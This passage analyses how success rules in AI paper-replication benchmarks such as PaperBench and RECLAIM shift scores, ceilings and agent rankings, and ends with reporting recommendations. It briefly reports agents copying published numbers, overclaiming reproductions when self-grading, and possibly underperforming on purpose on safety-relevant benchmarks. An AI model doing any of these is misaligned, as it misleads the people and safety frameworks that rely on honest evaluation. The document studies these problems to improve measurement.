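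Gundersen and colleagues used a similar category, "No Result", for papers on which they completed none of the experiments. They fully or partly reproduced 11 of the 22 papers, failed on six and got no result for five. The success rate is 50% if those five count as failures and 65% if they are left out. The difference between the two rates is due at least as much to the 40-hour limit and unclear descriptions as to whether the papers' claims are true. The six failures are not conclusive either, since the researchers acknowledge their own programs may contain bugs.

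RECLAIM uses the verdict "unverifiable" for attempts with too little evidence that anything ran. A sound run that misses the target normally counts as "partial", with a score of 6 or 7, whether the cause was a subtle mistake or bad luck. Recording unexplained misses separately would show readers how many failures might not be the agent's fault.

The main objection is that "undetermined" gives a team an easy way to avoid admitting failure. An agent could stop after one miss and blame the seed. To prevent this, the rule should require the quick checks first and state how much of the budget the team must be willing to use for repeat runs. The SemCoT attempt would not qualify as undetermined, because the agent had 31 hours left and declined a run that needed about two.

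## How the success rule changes a replication score and its meaning

Wang and colleagues published enough detail to score the same runs under several success rules. The table uses the first of their three evaluations, in which four models each attempted 1,029 figures from 36 papers with the original authors' code. The second row shows the benchmark's own rule, the 95% band plus an audit. Wang and colleagues also published the 80% results, and the other rows are calculated from their published counts.

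| Success rule | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures inside the 95% band, no audit | 93.4% | 81.4% | 78.2% | 84.5% |
| Figures inside the 95% band, with audit | 89.2% | 76.5% | 72.1% | 67.6% |
| Figures inside the 80% band, with audit | 82.0% | 63.9% | 61.3% | 47.7% |
| Papers with at least 75% of figures matched (95% band, audit) | 83% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
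| Papers with every figure matched (95% band, audit) | 39% | 25% | 17% | 19% |

Depending on the rule, Opus 5 scores anything from 39% to 93%, and Gemini from 19% to 84%.

Narrowing the band from 95% to 80% leaves the four models in the same order. But Opus 5's score falls by 7.2 points and Gemini's by 19.9, so the gap between them grows from 21.6 points to 34.3. One unusual paper could not have caused this, because even if Opus 5 lost nothing, Gemini would need heavy losses in at least three papers to widen the gap this much.

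Dropping the audit moves Gemini from last place to second, because the auditor, Codex, rejected 173 of Gemini's 869 matching numbers, compared with 43 of Opus 5's 961. Claude audited the same results and rejected fewer numbers from every model. It rejected none from Opus 5, which is itself a Claude model, but still ranked Gemini last. In the sample that people checked, Claude missed 15 of the 39 invalid results and Codex missed 8, so Codex's lower scores are probably more accurate.

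Requiring every figure to match also puts Gemini ahead of Sonnet 4.6, but only by seven papers to six, which is too small a difference to mean much.

### Why a narrower band costs some models more

Narrowing the band only affects results that lie between the old limits and the new ones. The number of these results depends on D, the shift caused by departing from the specified experiment. Suppose we know the mean and standard deviation of faithful runs exactly, so that a faithful run passes 95% of the time with the wider band and 80% with the narrower one. The table shows what happens to an agent whose mistakes shift every result by the same amount.

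| Shift, in standard deviations | Passes the 95% band | Passes the 80% band | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 1 | 83% | 60% | 23 points |
| 2 | 48% | 24% | 25 points |
| 3 | 15% | 4% | 11 points |
| 4 | 2% | under 1% | 2 points |

The narrower band lowers the score most for an agent whose results are slightly wrong, by one or two standard deviations, because badly wrong results already fail under the wider band. This could explain Gemini's large drop if many of its successes were slightly off but still within the wider band. Confirming this would require knowing how far each result was from its reference mean.

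The experiment with repaired code and instructions supports this explanation. With less to infer, all four models lost only 3 to 4 points when the band narrowed. The choice of band therefore also affects how useful the repairs appear. They add 23 points to Gemini's score under the 95% rule and 39 under the 80% rule.

### Partial results and code-only grading

Some benchmarks give credit for getting part of the way, as RECLAIM does with its partial scores of 6 and 7. Salunkhe and colleagues report large differences between partial and full success in the Retrain tier, where the agent has code but must train the model:

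| Agent | Partial result or better | Full reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 23 of 33 (70%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 of 33 (67%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, leads MiniMax-M2.7 by 39 points on partial results but by only 12 on full ones, so the two look fairly similar if only full reproductions count. The partial results show that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets the right experiment running much more often, although some of its misses may be due to chance.

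A stricter threshold of 9 would cut RECLAIM's overall success rate from 18% to 5%, because 52 of its 73 successes scored exactly 8, the grade for meeting the target with minor caveats. Most of the drop would reflect flaws in procedure or record-keeping that the grader considered harmless, not problems with the numbers themselves.

Ranking agents by success rate instead of average score can reverse their order. In the Run tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 papers and Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced 9, but Muse Spark had a slightly higher mean score (5.47 against 5.29). In the Reimplement tier, Muse Spark reproduced one more paper than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's mean score was almost a point higher. With so few attempts, neither agent has a clear lead in either tier.

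Letting agents grade themselves would distort the results far more. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the grader credited it with 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the grader credited it with 27.

PaperBench has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which skips the experiments and grades only whether the code appears to implement the paper. It keeps 3,674 of the 8,316 requirements and drops the 4,076 about running the code and the 566 about results. Starace and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, using the same agent software, scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.48, so one explains about 23% of the variation in the other. Random differences between attempts weaken any such correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger, but a code-only score is still a poor substitute for running the experiments.

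The full PaperBench score depends mostly on work other than matching results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main experiment, 21.0%, but no AI agent in those tests met more than 1.4% of the result requirements by weight. A score of 21% therefore does not mean that the agent reproduced 21% of the findings.

Psychologists faced the same problem in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies and judged them by several criteria in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*. Only 36% of the repeat studies found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals. The teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. The original effect fell inside the repeat study's 95% confidence interval in 47% of cases. When the researchers combined the data from each original study and its repeat, 68% of the effects were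 significant. Each criterion also has its own maximum. If an effect is real and both studies are the same size, the original estimate falls inside the new confidence interval only about 83% of the time, because both estimates vary.

### The highest score a perfect agent can expect

Even an agent that makes no mistakes will miss some targets by chance. If the band for target j accepts a faithful run with probability cⱼ, a perfect agent's expected score over N targets is

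(1/N) Σ cⱼ

With 95% bands, that is 95%. The ceiling can be much lower if the rule combines several figures into one verdict. For a paper with 20 independent figures, a perfect agent can expect the following:

| Rule | 95% bands | 80% bands |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of figures matched | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of matching at least 15 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Chance of matching all 20 | 36% | 1% |

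The 36% is 0.95 raised to the 20th power. Raising it to 95% would require each band to accept 99.74% of faithful runs. With five reference runs, each band's half-width would then grow from 3.0 to about 7.4 standard deviations, and the band would accept many more faulty runs.

However, figures from the same paper are rarely independent. Many share a program or a training run, so they tend to pass or fail together. With repaired materials, Opus 5 matched every figure in 23 of the 36 papers that Wang and colleagues used, while we would expect about 12 if each figure had an independent 95% chance of matching. Of its 48 failures, 19 came from one paper in which it matched nothing. If all 20 figures in a paper always passed or failed together, the ceiling would be 95%, so the true ceiling for such a paper is usually between 36% and 95%.

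Setting a minimum width for the band also raises the score a perfect agent would get, because it can only widen a band. At the 95% level, the 1% minimum applies to 197 of the 1,029 targets. If faithful runs always pass on those targets and pass 95% of the time on the rest, a perfect agent would score 96%. The same calculation for the 80% bands gives 84%, but Opus 5 scored 92.3% with those bands when it had repaired materials.

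Opus 5 may have beaten the calculated ceiling for several reasons. The minimum applies to more targets when the other bands are narrower, but it would have to apply to at least 633 of them to explain the whole difference. Unusual reference runs can also make a band too wide. For example, if four people get 80% and the fifth gets 85%, the 80% band runs from 77.2% to 84.8%, which easily includes the usual result. The benchmark also kept only targets whose published value fell inside the 95% band, and wide bands are more likely to contain it.

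Measuring the ceiling is therefore safer than calculating it from the stated confidence level. Benchmark designers can do this by scoring human runs under the same rule as the agents. With five human runs per target, they can set one aside, calculate a band from the other four and check whether the one set aside falls inside it. Repeating this for every run and every target gives a human score to compare with the agents' scores.

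Human runs matter even more when the tolerance is a fixed percentage, because the highest score to expect from faithful replications then depends on how much each result varies between runs. The table shows how often a faithful run would fall within 5% of the published value, assuming the published value also comes from a single run.

| Standard deviation, as a share of the value | Faithful runs accepted |
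|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 92% |
| 3% | 76% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 10% | 28% |

RECLAIM uses this 5% rule for many of its targets but has no human runs, so its ceiling is unknown. Agents that reproduce 10% and 27% of papers can still be compared, because both are probably far below the ceiling. But if an agent scored 85%, nobody could tell whether it had room to improve. Grading mistakes also lower the ceiling. On CORE-Bench, regrading and removing faulty tasks raised one agent's score from 78% to 95%.

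Starace and colleagues tested eight people on PaperBench, all of whom had a machine learning PhD or were working towards one. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 averaged 26.6%. Comparing the best human attempt with o1's average favours the humans, but even their best attempts fell far short of 100% in that time. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to score 100%, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs and lacks the script that PaperBench requires.

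### What each rule measures

Two agents can both score 60% for very different achievements. The table compares four common kinds of rule.

| What the agent has to do | What success mainly shows | How a faulty attempt can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Match exact figures | It recovered the full configuration, including the right data, settings and statistic | It adjusts the settings until the number matches |
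| Match an ordering or trend | The paper's central mechanism works in its program | The right ordering appears by chance, or the baseline is too weak |
| Run a convincing smaller version | It can design an experiment that fits a budget | The small test is too easy to challenge the claim |
| Write code that a grader accepts | It understood the method well enough to implement it | The code looks right but fails when someone runs it |

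Requiring exact figures also tests whether an agent can guess what the authors left out. Wang and colleagues reviewed replications that failed with the original materials but succeeded with repaired ones. About 35% of the reasons they identified involved clarifying what to measure or which table entry a program's output corresponded to. A researcher needs some skill at filling such gaps, but failing to guess an undocumented formula is weak evidence that an agent cannot run experiments.

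Falck and colleagues average five scores in Replica because a matching plot alone does not make a good replication. But averaging lets strong scores in some areas offset a serious fault in another. An attempt that got 0 for scientific integrity and 1 for everything else would still score 0.8, though in practice a judge who noticed cheating would probably lower the other scores too. RECLAIM avoids the problem by giving a zero for any serious breach, such as copying a number from the paper, and 53 runs received a zero for such breaches.

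### Strict and lenient rules as evidence of research ability

People often use these benchmarks to judge whether AI can do research. Starace and colleagues argue that a model with a high PaperBench score would have a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended machine learning research. People disagree about whether a strict or a lenient rule gives better evidence of research ability.

The case for a strict rule is that small mistakes matter more in original research. An agent reproducing a paper can notice a mistake by comparing its result with the published number. A new experiment has no such number, so an agent that often gets slightly wrong results will report them without knowing they are wrong. A lenient rule makes this weakness hard to see. A strict rule also leaves less to the grader's opinion and makes lucky successes less common.

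This argument is weaker if the agent can see the target. In RECLAIM and in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the agent knows the published value from the start, so it can keep looking for mistakes until the number matches. This helps with checking a paper, but it does not show that the agent would have found the mistakes without the answer. Replica removes the target figure from the paper, so an exact match there would be much stronger evidence of research ability, provided the agent could not find the original figure online or remember it from training.

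The case for a lenient rule is that researchers rarely need to match another team's results to the third decimal place. To build on a method, they need to know that it works and roughly how well. A strict rule also penalizes the agent for gaps in the paper and differences between machines. All four models reproduced over 90% of figures with repaired materials, so much of the difference between them with the original code came from how well they coped with incomplete information. Many human researchers would also fail if research required exact agreement.

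A success rule would give the best evidence if it required the agent to run the specified experiment, without seeing the published result if possible, and an auditor to trace the agent's result to its source. The tolerance should reflect measured variation between runs, and a claimed improvement should count as reproduced only if the agent finds an improvement of some minimum size. An agent that meets these conditions has shown that it can carry out an experiment reliably, even if its number differs slightly from the published one.

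### Using the scores in safety decisions

A rule that is too strict or too lenient can have serious consequences when the score informs a safety decision. Starace and colleagues suggest that PaperBench could serve as a measure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, all of which tie safeguards to what a model can do. A strict rule makes it easier for a company to show that a model is not yet capable of automating research, because the model fails more often. A company that wants to advertise the model's research skills has a reason to prefer a lenient rule.

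A success threshold such as "50% on PaperBench" would be ambiguous. The Code-Dev version gave o1 almost twice the score that the full benchmark did. In the full version, 93% of the requirements concern code or execution, so an agent might pass 50% without reproducing any results, depending on the weights. Scores also depend on the agent software. When Starace and colleagues prevented agents from finishing early and changed their instructions, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their order. PaperBench also sets no limit on time or computing power, although its developers encourage users to report both.

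For some risks, a replication shouldn't have to match the published result closely to count as a success. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a test of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, intended to judge how well restricting access to such tools works. If an agent rebuilds a tool that is slightly less accurate than the original but just as useful to an attacker, it would fail under a rule based on the published accuracy, and the restriction would look more effective than it is. The rule should set the lowest performance that would make the tool dangerous and count any rebuilt tool that reaches it as a success.

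A low score is weak evidence of safety if the agent had little time, poor software or a reason to hold back. Starace and colleagues warn that agents may deliberately underperform on such a benchmark. Before relying on a low score, a company should test whether the same model does better with more time, other software or repaired materials. If the score is high, the company should check especially for copied results and for papers whose code the model may have seen during training.

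### What a published score should state

A useful report of the first evaluation by Wang and colleagues could be as short as this: "With the authors' code, Opus 5 reproduced 89.2% of 1,029 figures from 36 papers, in one session per paper of up to 24 hours. A result counted if it fell inside a band based on five human runs and passed an audit. The score is 82.0% with a narrower band and 93.4% without the audit."

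It should also mention how the benchmark selected those figures, because Opus 5's successes make up only 63% of the original list of 1,463.

Another good practice is to show the results at every possible threshold. Falck and colleagues plot the share of tasks on which each agent reaches each score. Their agent Faraday leads at every threshold on the machine learning tasks, so its lead there does not depend on the choice of threshold. It also leads at almost every threshold on the tasks from other sciences.

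Anyone who publishes a replication score should state:

- **Targets:** how many papers and results the test covers, who chose them, and which ones they excluded and why.
- **Materials:** whether the agent had the authors' code, data and trained models, and whether it could see the published result.
- **Resources:** the agent software, time limit, hardware and number of attempts, and how many attempts ran out of time.
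- **Matching rule:** the tolerance for figures, the minimum effect for orderings and trends, and whether a result can fail for being too good.
- **Scale:** how much smaller the experiments were than the originals, if at all.
- **Audit:** who checked how the agent produced its results, and how often that check was wrong in a human-reviewed sample.
- **Combination:** how the separate verdicts became one score, and how much of it comes from matching results rather than from writing or running code.
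- **Ceiling:** what faithful human runs score under the same rule.
- **Uncertainty:** how much the score varies between repeated evaluations, allowing for figures from the same paper that pass or fail together.
- **Sensitivity:** the score under at least one stricter and one more lenient rule, and whether the ranking of agents changes.
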